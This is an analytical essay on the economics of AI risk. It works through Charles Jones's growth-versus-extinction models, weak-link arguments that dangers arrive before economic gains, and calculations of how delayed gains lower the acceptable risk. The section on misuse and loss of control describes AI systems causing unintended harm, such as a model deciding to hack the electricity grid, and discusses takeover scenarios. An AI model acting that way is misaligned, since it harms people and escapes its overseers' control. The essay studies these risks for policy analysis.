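# When AI's dangers arrive before its economic gains: timing, discounting and the case for acceleration

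## What growth-versus-risk models assume about timing

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of the work of scientists and engineers might make economies grow several times faster than they do now. It might also cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. A small branch of economics studies how much risk of catastrophe faster growth is worth. The answer bears on whether governments and companies should favour acceleration, which means making more capable AI systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would.

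Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, put the question in compact mathematical form in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He argued in a talk for the webinar series Markus Academy (2023) that nuclear technology is a poor comparison because AI combines a danger of extinction with enormous potential benefits, so a society that avoids the danger may also give up the benefits.

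### The terms of the trade

Economists usually model such a choice as if it were made by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who picks the policy with the highest total expected well-being across everyone. They use the planner to work out what a given set of values implies. The people who make the real decisions may have different values from the public. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones remarks that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

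To describe danger, the planner needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, the probability of surviving T years is exp(−hazard × T). A hazard of 1% a year gives a 90% chance of surviving ten years and a 67% chance of surviving forty.

Discounting gives later well-being less weight than earlier well-being. At a discount rate of 2% a year, well-being ten years away counts for 82% as much as the same well-being today, and a steady stream that never ends is worth fifty times its yearly amount (1 divided by 0.02). Some of the rate may be pure time preference, which means valuing well-being less only because it comes later. Mortality is another reason to discount. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) extends a 1985 model by the economist Olivier Blanchard in which a constant death rate is enough to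 produce exponential discounting. Mortality enters the algebra in the same way as the hazard rate, so a 1% yearly chance of dying reduces the expected value of the future exactly as much as a 1% rate of pure time preference.

The planner also needs a rule for turning consumption into well-being, which economists call a utility function. Its curvature, gamma, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much if gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being has no upper limit, but it does have one when gamma is above 1. On Jones's scale for gamma = 2, an average American today has a yearly well-being of 6, and no increase in consumption can raise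 it above 7.

The last ingredient is the value of a year of life, which puts lost lives and extra consumption into the same units. Jones starts from a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million. (If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.) A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption. The ratio is well above one because the last dollar a person spends matters much less than the first. Both inputs have since risen, but the ratio has hardly changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $13.2 million for 2023, or $330,000 for each of 40 years. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s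 existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts consumption per person that year at about $56,000, which makes the ratio 5.9.

### Choosing how long to use AI

In the simpler of his two models, Jones lets the planner choose the number of years, T, for which society uses an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a hazard δ (delta). Afterwards the survivors stay at the consumption level they have reached, forever. Another year of use is worth having as long as

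δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption.

Suppose that AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and that the hazard (δ) is 1%. With v at 6, the risk from another year of use is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so the planner goes ahead. But v rises with consumption, because richer people have more to lose by dying, and the planner stops when v reaches g/δ, which here is 10.

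How soon that happens depends heavily on gamma. Under logarithmic utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow about 55-fold for v to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. With gamma = 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, and a 57% increase in consumption is enough. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth.

| Gamma | Years of use, hazard 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of use, hazard 2% |
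|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

So a planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in living standards. (US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.) If the hazard doubles, the same planner never switches the AI on. The decision reverses because Jones's two example hazards fall on either side of the break-even point. With v at 6 and growth at 10%, the expected loss equals the gain at a hazard of 10/6, or about 1.7% a year. Gamma doesn't affect that threshold because Jones fits every version of the utility function to the same starting v of 6.

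The break-even hazard depends on income, because poorer people have more to gain from growth and, in this accounting, less to lose. For someone who consumes half the US average, a gamma of 2 implies that a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of that person's own consumption, which raises the break-even hazard to 4% a year.

None of these inputs is a forecast. Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", and he picks 10% growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His model also leaves out all other growth. If the planner declines the AI, consumption stays flat forever, which makes AI look better than it would against an economy that was already growing.

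### Growth and danger at the same instant

Jones describes T as the intensity with which society uses the AI, so the forty years in the table are not calendar years. He states the simplification this involves: "All growth and existential risk is realized immediately rather than over time." If the planner chooses T = 40, humanity faces the whole one-in-three risk at once, and if it survives, everyone immediately becomes 55 times richer.

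Because of this assumption, the discount rate does not affect the answer. The well-being that extinction would take away and the extra consumption are both streams that begin today and never end. Each is worth 100 times its yearly amount at a discount rate of 1%, and 20 times at 5%. The multiplier is the same for both streams, so it cancels, and the planner in the example above compares 6 with 10 at either rate. Population cancels for the same reason, since more people means more lives at risk and more people to enjoy the growth.

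A patient planner and an impatient one therefore choose the same T. They would not if the extra consumption began some years after the danger, because the planner would then discount the 10 by more than the 6. Jones's review of earlier research mentions work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who note that growth could slow at first while firms reorganise, as it did with electricity and information technology. He left this delay out of the equations, which was reasonable for a first model meant to isolate the effect of gamma.

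### A single gamble on faster growth

Jones's richer model replaces the dial with a yes-or-no decision about whether society should develop AI. If nothing goes wrong, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but there is also a one-time chance that it kills everyone. In a July 2025 presentation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones called this "The Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

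Without AI, consumption in this model grows by 2% a year. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each future year and discounts it at an effective rate r, which equals pure time preference plus the ordinary death rate minus the birth rate. Births lower r because they add people whose well-being counts. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so r is 2%.

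The quantity of interest is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of catastrophe at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

The case of gamma = 2 is easy to check by hand. Yearly well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. If well-being were at its maximum of 7 every year, total discounted welfare per person alive today would be 7/0.02, or 350. With 2% growth, the total falls short of 350 by 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. With 10% growth, it falls short by 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8.3, which leaves 341.7. Growing five times as fast forever therefore raises total welfare by only about 5%. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

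Jones finds a cutoff of 35% for a gamma of 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility, and 1.9% for a gamma of 3. He also tries the extreme case of a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite on the day of adoption. The cutoff then rises to 93% near logarithmic utility, but only to 7.1% and 2.6% for gammas of 2 and 3, because well-being was already close to its ceiling. All these figures assume that AI leaves ordinary death rates unchanged. The cutoffs for gammas of 2 and 3 are far higher when AI also lengthens lives.

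Researchers' guesses about the danger fall in the same range as the cutoffs. Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues, and Jones reports that their median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Near logarithmic utility, a planner who believed either number would adopt AI. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the planner would decline, though at gamma = 2 and a risk of 5% the decision is close enough that a small change in the assumptions could reverse it.

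Jones assumes that the planner considers the certain death of a tenth of the population as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, and treating it that way could lower the cutoffs.

Time matters more here than in the model with the dial because the benefits of faster growth accumulate gradually. After ten years, consumption is 2.7 times its starting level with AI and 1.2 times without it. The discount rate therefore stays in the formula for the cutoff. But the risk and the benefits still start on the same day. The entire risk falls on the day of adoption, and growth immediately rises from 2% to 10%, with no interval in which companies rebuild their operations or workers learn new jobs.

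Jones has since used other timings. His 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk places the danger at the end of a waiting period, during which people go on earning and consuming. The wait is ten years in the main case and between five and twenty in the variations. In a more recent essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones instead delays the large gains, arguing that "weak links", essential tasks that nobody has yet automated, will hold back total output. The same weak links may bring the danger forward, since someone with a powerful AI could do great harm by breaking a single one, for instance by hacking the financial system. A model that allows for this needs separate assumptions about when the danger starts, when the extra growth starts, and how heavily the planner discounts each.

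## The argument that danger comes before prosperity

Jones makes the clearest case for expecting AI's dangers before its economic gains in an essay on weak links in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He writes that weak links delay the gains but "may actually speed up the risks".

Jones explained why in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. He compared production to a chain of twenty links. Making seventeen of them infinitely strong has a limited effect, because the chain can still bear no more than the weakest of the other three. Breaking any one link makes the whole chain useless. So an AI that can perform only some of the economy's tasks may add little to growth and still be able to do enormous damage. Jones said that the good takes decades, but "the bad can happen very quickly".

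### Why unlimited software would add only about 2%

Economists used this idea long before the current wave of AI. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model of economic development, as the journal's managing editor recounts on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). The shuttle would still have exploded if every other part had been flawless, and a seal ten times better than necessary wouldn't have made it fly any better.

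Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the idea into equations in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Total output depends on how much of each task gets done and on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so output falls to zero if any task stops and stays finite even with an unlimited amount of one task.

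Take a task, or a group of tasks, that accounts for a share s of all costs. Suppose its quantity changes to m times today's level while everything else stays fixed. Total output then changes by a factor of

[(1 − s) + s × m^(−(1−σ)/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

As m grows without limit, the term containing m shrinks to zero and the factor becomes

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent in this last expression is −1. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would multiply total output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones uses this example in his talks, along with the rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises output by that task's share of the economy.

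The rule holds only for small shares and for σ close to 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, unlimited software adds just 0.9% to output. They also consider AI doing all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, with infinite productivity. Assuming this work makes up a third of the economy, output rises by 19% with σ = 0.3 (their March 2026 draft gives 18%) and by 50% with σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from the published essay but gives the replaced share as half of all inputs, which would require a σ of 0.2. Either way, Jones's two best-known figures, 2% for software and 19% for cognitive labour, rely on different values of σ. If σ were 0.5 for both, the software figure would still be 2%, but the gain from cognitive labour would be at least 50%.

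Much therefore depends on σ. Nobody has measured it directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily machines substitute for workers. One review of these studies found an average of 0.3, and more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits, because machines can take over new tasks, which makes machines and workers more interchangeable than the tasks themselves. They also cite evidence from computers. If σ is below 1, a task that becomes abundant should earn a smaller share of income, since its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Computers' share of US business income did fall, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, while computing power multiplied. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it comes from gradual changes in costs, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when an essential task suddenly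 fails.

### What a broken link costs

The same formula gives the effect of damage. The table applies it to a task with a 2% share of costs, such as software.

| Change in the task | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +2% | +0.9% |
| Doubles | +1% | +0.7% |
| Halves | −2% | −3% |
| Falls by 90% | −15% | −51% |
| Falls by 99% | −66% | −95% |
| Stops | −100% | −100% |

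At σ = 0.5, losing half of the task reduces output by as much as an infinite supply of it would add. A lower σ makes the gains smaller and the losses larger. Jones is pessimistic about fast growth because he assumes a low σ, and the same assumption should make him more worried about sabotage. At his preferred value of 0.3, a 90% cut in the task lowers output by more than fifty times as much as the best possible improvement would raise it.

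The table doesn't account for how long losses and gains last. If engineers restore the task within a month, a 15% loss of output reduces that year's production by a little over 1%, whereas a 2% gain from better software would continue every year. When something essential fails, people also move workers and equipment to the damaged task or find another way to do it. A broken link on its own therefore causes a deep recession, and it becomes a catastrophe only if the damage spreads faster than people can repair it, or kills the people who would do the repairs.

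Even so, breaking a link can take little effort. A commentary on interest.co.nz describes how Iran, with only occasional and unpredictable strikes, could frighten insurers into refusing to cover ships in the Strait of Hormuz, disrupting supply chains and financial markets around the world without having to sink every tanker. Jones's equivalent for AI is an attack that resets every customer's balance at a large financial institution to zero.

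### The argument step by step

Put as a series of premises, the position looks like this:

1. Producing far more than today requires improving nearly every essential task, because the tasks that lag behind limit the total.
2. Causing enormous harm requires breaking only one essential task, or building one weapon such as an engineered virus.
3. A single person, group or AI system can do this without anyone's cooperation, while growth depends on millions of firms and workers changing what they do.
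4. AI will become very good at some tasks that are useful for attack, such as hacking, well before it can do nearly everything.
5. Therefore the same line of AI systems will make enormous harm possible before it makes the economy grow much faster.

A post on the blog Future Economist, written after a lecture by Jones in Berkeley, summarizes this argument as "delayed benefits, immediate harms" and adds that even limited deployment can cause harm.

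The fourth premise is stronger than it may look. AI companies set out to automate software engineering early because it helps them build better AI. Software is a small part of the economy by cost, but power grids, banks and laboratories all run on it, so a system that is superhuman at software can reach many other links. In the interview McDowell published, Jones said that an AI able to do anything the best software engineer can do on a computer either already existed or would within five years. He thought Anthropic's Mythos model had already matched the best human hackers.

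The second premise is easier to dispute, because an attack is also a chain of steps. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to design a virus, obtain the materials, grow it, check that it works and release it. An AI that excels at design doesn't help a terrorist who can't run a laboratory, and defenders need to block only one step. Weak links should therefore make attacks as slow to benefit from partial automation as factories are.

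Jones concedes that the attacker might need a laboratory and that most attempts would probably fail, but he answers that the attacker can have the AI design a hundred viruses. If each had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 63%. An attacker may need only one success, whereas an economy gains little from a process that fails 99 times in 100. The calculation assumes that the attempts fail for separate reasons, which would not be true if the attacker had no laboratory, because then all hundred would fail.

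How much this objection matters depends on the kind of attack. Hacking has few physical steps, and according to the interest.co.nz commentary, a hacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender, even with Mythos, probably can't find them all. Biological attacks have more steps, so there are more places to stop them. The attacks that AI makes easy soonest are also the ones that people are most likely to recover from, so the case for early large-scale harm is stronger than the case for early extinction.

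The first premise is about income, so it does not show that all of AI's benefits will come late. Some do not need the whole economy to change. A new drug can save lives even if factories and offices work exactly as before. It still has to go through trials, approval and manufacturing, but that process is much shorter than the one that leads to 10% growth. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may turn out to matter more for human well-being than faster growth.

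The premises also don't determine how long the gap will be. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, accepts much of what Jones says but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. If he is right, danger might still come before prosperity, but only by a few years. Jones himself calls his essay "inherently speculative" and predicts that it will prove wrong in many respects, in a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*.

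### Misuse and loss of control

Jones describes two ways powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, one of which is misuse. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he imagined a future chatbot that can answer any question the best human expert could and that anyone can use for $20 a month. In his example, someone asks it for a virus that is far more lethal than Covid-19 or smallpox and takes three weeks to cause symptoms, and for a cure to keep to themselves.

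He compared this with nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far partly because very few parties had them and others could watch those few. If each of the world's 8 billion people had a red button and a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, the world should expect eight presses a year. The danger depends on the most reckless user, whereas growth depends on what ordinary firms manage to do with the technology, so the two can move at very different speeds. Jones pointed out in the same talk that once a company has invented a better algorithm, it can offer it to billions of people very quickly. Someone may need only a subscription to misuse it, while a company may have to redesign its operations to use it well.

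The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm that no human intended. Jones asks his audience to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien spaceship near Pluto, heading for Earth. People would be thrilled at first, but then they might remember that when a more advanced society met a less advanced one, it usually went badly for the less advanced one. He borrows a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us forever?"

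The weak-links argument applies less well to extinction through a deliberate AI takeover. An AI that wiped out humanity while it still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. To replace humans for good, it would need machines that can do nearly every essential task, and an economy with such machines would already be capable of explosive growth. On this reasoning, extinction of this kind might come no earlier than the prosperity.

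But an AI system could do terrible damage long before it could survive without people. It might not protect the people it depends on, either because it misjudged the consequences or because its goals gave no weight to its own survival. Jones applies the image of the broken link to both misuse and loss of control, and says that either a bad actor or the model itself could decide to hack the electricity grid. His argument that danger comes before prosperity is convincing for misuse. For loss of control, it depends on whether a system must be self-sufficient before it becomes dangerous, which can't be determined from the existence of weak links.

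### Does slow growth leave time to prepare?

The same research once seemed to support a more comfortable conclusion. Jones and Tonetti presented their simulations in a Markus Academy webinar in February 2026, which Pablo Balsinde, then a doctoral student, summarised in *Past Automation and Future AI*. He concludes that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, and that humanity "may have time" to solve the problems of inequality, political economy and AI's existential risks. The wording may not be Jones's or Tonetti's. The inference is natural, and for inequality it is a good one. AI can't replace most workers until it can do most of their tasks, so whatever delays the growth delays the disruption too. But the inference covers existential risk only if the danger can't arrive before the growth either.

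Jones says he was reassured at first. When he saw how slowly growth accelerated in the simulations, he thought his children's generation would have twenty or thirty years to adapt to changes in the job market. He reasoned that if an AI able to build a dangerous virus was equally far away, "we're fine". He abandoned that thought when he realised that the harm needs only one broken link, and by June he was "probably more worried than I was a year ago". His lecture slides show the shift. In his slides for a February 2026 talk, he discussed weak links and catastrophic risks without connecting the timing of the two, and advised using the intervening years to prepare. In his slides for a talk on 1 May, he kept the advice but warned that "downside risks could come sooner".

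Jones and Tonetti assume that research also has weak links, so that the work people still have to do holds back partly automated laboratories. If this applies to AI research, it will slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities along with everything else. But it won't protect against capabilities that already exist or need only a small further advance.

### Late gains can still be enormous

This argument allows for very large economic gains from AI, but the weak-link formula concentrates them at the end. Suppose that the twenty links have equal shares of costs and σ is 0.5. Making one link unlimited raises output by about 5%. Making seventeen unlimited multiplies it by 6.7, and making nineteen unlimited multiplies it by 20. Once all twenty are unlimited, output has no limit. If σ is 0.3, the multiples for seventeen and nineteen links fall to 2.3 and 3.6, but making all twenty unlimited still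 removes the limit on output. In the Jones and Tonetti simulations, growth can eventually explode if no task permanently requires people.

Jones thinks the internet changed the world a great deal between 1990 and 2020, and that AI will change it more between 2015 and 2045. He told an audience at the San Francisco Fed that a transformation that takes thirty years can be just as profound as one that takes five.

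The case for acceleration depends in part on whether AI's gains are small or just late. If they were small, a planner would refuse to run much risk for them, and their timing would hardly matter. If they are huge but late, the planner has to weigh a danger that starts almost at once against gains that may be decades away, and the decision can depend on how long the wait is and how much less a future gain counts than a present one.

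## How a delay in the gains lowers the acceptable risk

One change to Jones's yes-or-no model is enough to quantify the effect of delayed gains. The planner still decides today whether society should develop AI, and the one-time risk of extinction still falls today. But if humanity survives, consumption keeps growing at the old rate (g0) of 2% a year for L years (the benefit lag) and then grows at 10%. Jones has not published this extension of his model. It keeps all of his inputs, including the effective discount rate (r) of 2%.

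### The formula for the lag

Let W be total discounted welfare without AI, and let G be what AI adds to that total if nothing goes wrong. With gamma = 2 and no lag, W is 325 and G is 16.7, the difference between 341.7 and 325. In these terms the risk cutoff is G ÷ (W + G). Written as odds, it takes a simpler form:

cutoff ÷ (1 − cutoff) = G ÷ W

A cutoff of 5%, for example, means odds of 1 to 19. W describes a world without AI, so the lag doesn't affect it. The odds therefore shrink in the same proportion as G.

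Until year L, people consume the same amount with AI as without it, so G comes entirely from the years after that. From then on, consumption grows at 10% forever with AI and 2% forever without it, as in the original model. But the faster growth starts L years from now, so the planner multiplies the gain by exp(−r × L). Consumption will also have grown by a factor of exp(g0 × L) by then, which makes further growth less valuable.

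The case of gamma = 2 shows by how much. Yearly well-being is 7 − 1/c, so all that growth can ever do is shrink the 1/c. After 20 years of ordinary growth, consumption is 1.49 times today's level and 1/c has already fallen from 1 to 0.67. AI then has only 67% as much left to work on. For other values of gamma above 1, the part that growth can shrink is proportional to c^(1−γ), so the general factor is exp(−(γ − 1) × g0 × L). Putting the two factors together gives

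G with a lag of L = G with no lag × exp(−[r + (γ − 1) × g0] × L)

The cutoff risk, expressed as odds, shrinks by exactly this exponential factor. The exponent doesn't include the growth rate that AI eventually delivers or the value of a year of life. Those two inputs determine how large the gain is before any delay, but not how quickly a delay erodes it.

With gamma = 2, the gain G shrinks at 2% + 2%, or 4%, a year. A 20-year delay multiplies it by exp(−0.8), or 0.45, which reduces G from 16.7 to 7.5. The odds fall to 7.5/325, and the cutoff for acceptable risk falls from 4.9% to 2.3%.

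### Dying before the gains, and being richer when they come

In Jones's calibration, half of r is the ordinary death rate of 1% a year. At that rate, 18% of the people alive today will die within 20 years and 33% within 40. If faster growth came only after they died, they would bear all of the initial danger and receive none of the gains. The other half of r is time preference minus the birth rate, and people disagree much more about that.

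The (γ − 1) × g0 part of the exponent would remain even if the planner were perfectly patient and nobody died, because the people who receive AI's gains will be better off than people are now. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to a person who is twice as rich. But growth adds a percentage to consumption, and one percent of a doubled income is twice as many dollars, so one percent more consumption is worth half as much to the richer person. This is why the term uses γ − 1 instead of γ. Under logarithmic utility, where γ = 1, the larger dollar gain fully offsets the lower value of each dollar, and only r is left in the exponent.

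The table gives the cutoffs for several waits. In Conversable Economist's reading, Jones expects modest growth effects "for a decade or two", so 10 and 20 years are the natural cases to look at. The longest wait, 75 years, is the delay before explosive growth in the Jones and Tonetti simulations, according to Princeton's summary.

| Years before faster growth begins | Cutoff, gamma = 1.01 | Cutoff, gamma = 2 | Cutoff, gamma = 3 |
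|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 26% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 19% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 75 | 11% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

For gamma = 2, the acceptable odds halve with every 17 years that the gains are delayed. They halve every 12 years for gamma = 3, and every 34 years when utility is close to logarithmic (gamma near 1).

Whether the lag changes the decision depends on what the planner believed beforehand. A planner with gamma = 2 who puts the risk at 3% adopts AI if the faster growth starts within about 12 years and refuses if it takes longer. At the survey medians of 5% and 10%, a planner with the same gamma would refuse even without a lag, although the decision at 5% is close without a lag and no longer close with a 20-year one. Near logarithmic utility, the lag doesn't reverse the decision at either median, because even a 75-year wait leaves the cutoff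 at almost 11%. Curvature therefore still matters more than timing, and anyone who found Jones's 35% plausible will not become cautious merely because the gains are late.

AI will presumably add something to growth before it transforms the economy, so the formula is too pessimistic in assuming that it adds nothing during the wait. Suppose AI adds one percentage point from the start, so that consumption grows at 3% a year for 20 years and at 10% after that. With gamma = 2, the cutoff is then 2.8%. The early gains reverse about a fifth of the drop in the cutoff that the lag caused.

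### Infinite consumption, twenty years late

In Jones's own model, an immediate singularity raised the cutoff for gamma = 2 from 4.9% to 7.1%. The lag formula works for any rate of AI growth, so it also applies here. If consumption becomes infinite in 20 years instead of today, the cutoff is 3.3%. So a planner with gamma = 2 would accept a larger risk for 10% growth that starts immediately than for unlimited wealth in 20 years.

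The two prospects are equally attractive when the singularity is about ten years away. With gamma = 3, this break-even wait is only five years. When utility is close to logarithmic, it is about 160 years, because well-being then has almost no ceiling and infinite consumption is worth far more than fast growth.

With a gamma of 2 or 3, the size of the eventual gains hardly matters past a certain point, but the date they begin matters a good deal. People sometimes argue for acceleration on the grounds that the potential gains are so vast that a few decades' delay can't matter. That argument holds if utility is close to logarithmic, but not with a gamma this high.

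### If the danger waits as well

So far, only the gains have been delayed, while the danger has stayed at date zero. To see how much of the effect comes from this mismatch rather than from the delay itself, suppose that both arrive in 20 years. The planner then discounts the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount, so r cancels out, as it did in Jones's model with the dial. People will still be richer by then, which makes the extra growth worth less and their lives worth slightly more. With gamma = 2, the cutoff is 3.2%.

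About 1.6 percentage points of the drop from 4.9% to 2.3% would therefore occur even if the danger and the gains arrived together. The remaining 1.0 comes from the danger arriving first. The next table shows how this split varies with gamma. It also includes the opposite case, in which growth speeds up today and the one-time danger comes in 20 years.

| Timing | Cutoff, gamma = 1.01 | Cutoff, gamma = 2 | Cutoff, gamma = 3 |
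|---|---|---|---|
| Gains now, danger in 20 years | 44% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Both now | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Both in 20 years | 34% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Danger now, gains in 20 years | 26% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Near logarithmic utility, delaying both the danger and the gains makes almost no difference to the acceptable risk, and almost all of the fall from 35% to 26% occurs because the danger arrives before the gains. With gamma = 3, most of the fall would happen even if both were delayed together. Economists who are cautious because they think extra consumption soon loses its value should therefore be cautious about late gains, whether or not the danger comes early.

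A planner with gamma = 2 would still accept about three times as much risk if the gains came 20 years before the danger (7.1%) as if they came 20 years after it (2.3%). If the danger arrives in 10 years and the gains in 20, the highest acceptable risk is 2.7%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the favourable order in more detail in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider an AI that takes over the world's decisions, raises growth at once and then, at a known later date, causes human extinction with certainty. With a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, a planner would choose this AI only if extinction were at least 42 years away under logarithmic utility, or 196 years away with a gamma of 1.5.

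The second of those figures depends heavily on how they set up the utility function. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, and with a gamma of 1.5 this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. A planner with these values has very little to gain from getting richer. But the conclusion doesn't depend on their calibration. With Jones's inputs and gamma = 2, the planner would accept certain extinction in about 150 years in return for 10% growth starting today, because at a 2% discount rate a loss that far away counts for only a twentieth of the same loss now. Discounting gives less weight to whichever comes later, the harm or the benefit, so the case for caution from the lag is only as good as the evidence that the danger comes first.

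### A wait of unknown length

Nobody knows how long the gains will take, and this uncertainty affects how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the wait is equally likely to be 10 or 30 years. With gamma = 2, a 10-year wait leaves 67% of the gain and a 30-year wait leaves 30%, for an average of 49%. A wait known to be 20 years leaves 45%. The average is higher when the wait is uncertain because exponential discounting removes more of the gain in earlier years than in later ones.

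A wider spread has a larger effect. If the gains have the same chance of beginning in every year, so that the wait follows an exponential distribution, and the average wait is 20 years, the factor is

1 ÷ (1 + 0.04 × 20) = 0.56

The cutoff rises from 2.3% to 2.8%, the same level as if the wait were certain to last about 15 years. Under this distribution, growth has a 39% chance of taking off within ten years, and those cases account for most of the increase.

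People probably don't want to be treated this way. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies choices in which the prize is fixed and the payment date is random. Anyone who maximises expected discounted utility, as Jones's planner does, must prefer the random date to a certain one with the same average. In the paper's experiment, which used real incentives, almost all subjects violated this rule. A planner who followed their preferences would give AI no such credit for the chance of an early payoff.

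The factor of 0.56 also depends on the wait and the danger being independent, which they may not be. If AI transforms the economy within five years, it is probably extremely capable, and the risk of losing control of it may be higher too. The early gains would then count for less, because humanity would be less likely to survive to enjoy them. If the faster growth might never come, the planner also has to multiply the gain by the probability that it does. A one-in-four chance of no acceleration would lower the factor from 0.56 to 0.42, slightly below the factor for a wait known to be 20 years.

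### What one year sooner is worth

Most decisions about AI affect when more capable systems arrive rather than whether AI is ever adopted. Subsidising data centres or loosening a safety rule, for example, brings them forward, perhaps by a year. The lag formula also gives the value of getting them a year sooner.

With gamma = 2, the gain from AI shrinks by 4% for each year of waiting, so moving the gains a year closer is worth about 4% of G. With no lag, that is 0.67 out of a total of 341.7, and the planner would accept a policy that speeds up AI by a year if it adds less than 0.20 percentage points (about 1 in 500) to the chance of extinction. With a 20-year lag, it is 0.30 out of 332.5, and the limit falls to 0.09 percentage points (about 1 in 1,100).

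A year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 on Jones's scale, so 0.30 corresponds to about 18 days of life per person alive today. With no lag, the figure is 41 days.

This ignores that a catastrophe would also come sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord explains why that matters in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose all progress jumps ahead by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because of an asteroid, people skip a year at the present quality of life and get an extra year at the final, presumably much better, quality. But if progress itself leads to the end, for instance through an invention that inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner and nothing replaces the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the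 best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

Ord claims only that the value of advancing progress depends on what will eventually end humanity, not that advancing it is bad. He also leaves out discounting, and regards a case for progress that rests on impatience as very troubling. Jones's planner does discount, and believes that AI will cause extinction with some probability p below 1, so both of Ord's cases apply, with different weights. With a 20-year lag and gamma = 2, a year's acceleration is worth 18 days per person if AI turns out to be safe and loses 365 days per person if it turns out to be fatal. These balance when p is 4.8%, compared with 10% when there is no lag.

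A delay in the gains matters more for the decision to accelerate AI than for the decision to adopt it. If the gains came immediately, accelerating AI by a year would be worthwhile at a risk of 5%, the lower survey median, and would make no net difference at 10%, the higher median. If the gains come 20 years after the dangers, the same acceleration is a net loss at both risk levels, though only a slight one at 5%. This is true even if acceleration doesn't make AI more dangerous.

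A planner who would reject AI outright may still oppose a short pause. With a 20-year lag, the planner rejects AI at any risk above 2.3%, but at risks between 2.3% and 4.8% would still rather have it now than a year from now. A year's delay reduces the discounted gain by 4% and the discounted loss by less than 2%, so a short delay leaves the planner worse off. If the risk were 4% and waiting did nothing to reduce it, a delay would have to last more than 17 years to be better than going ahead today. A brief pause makes sense for this planner only if people use it to make AI safer.

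### Safety research, rivals and health

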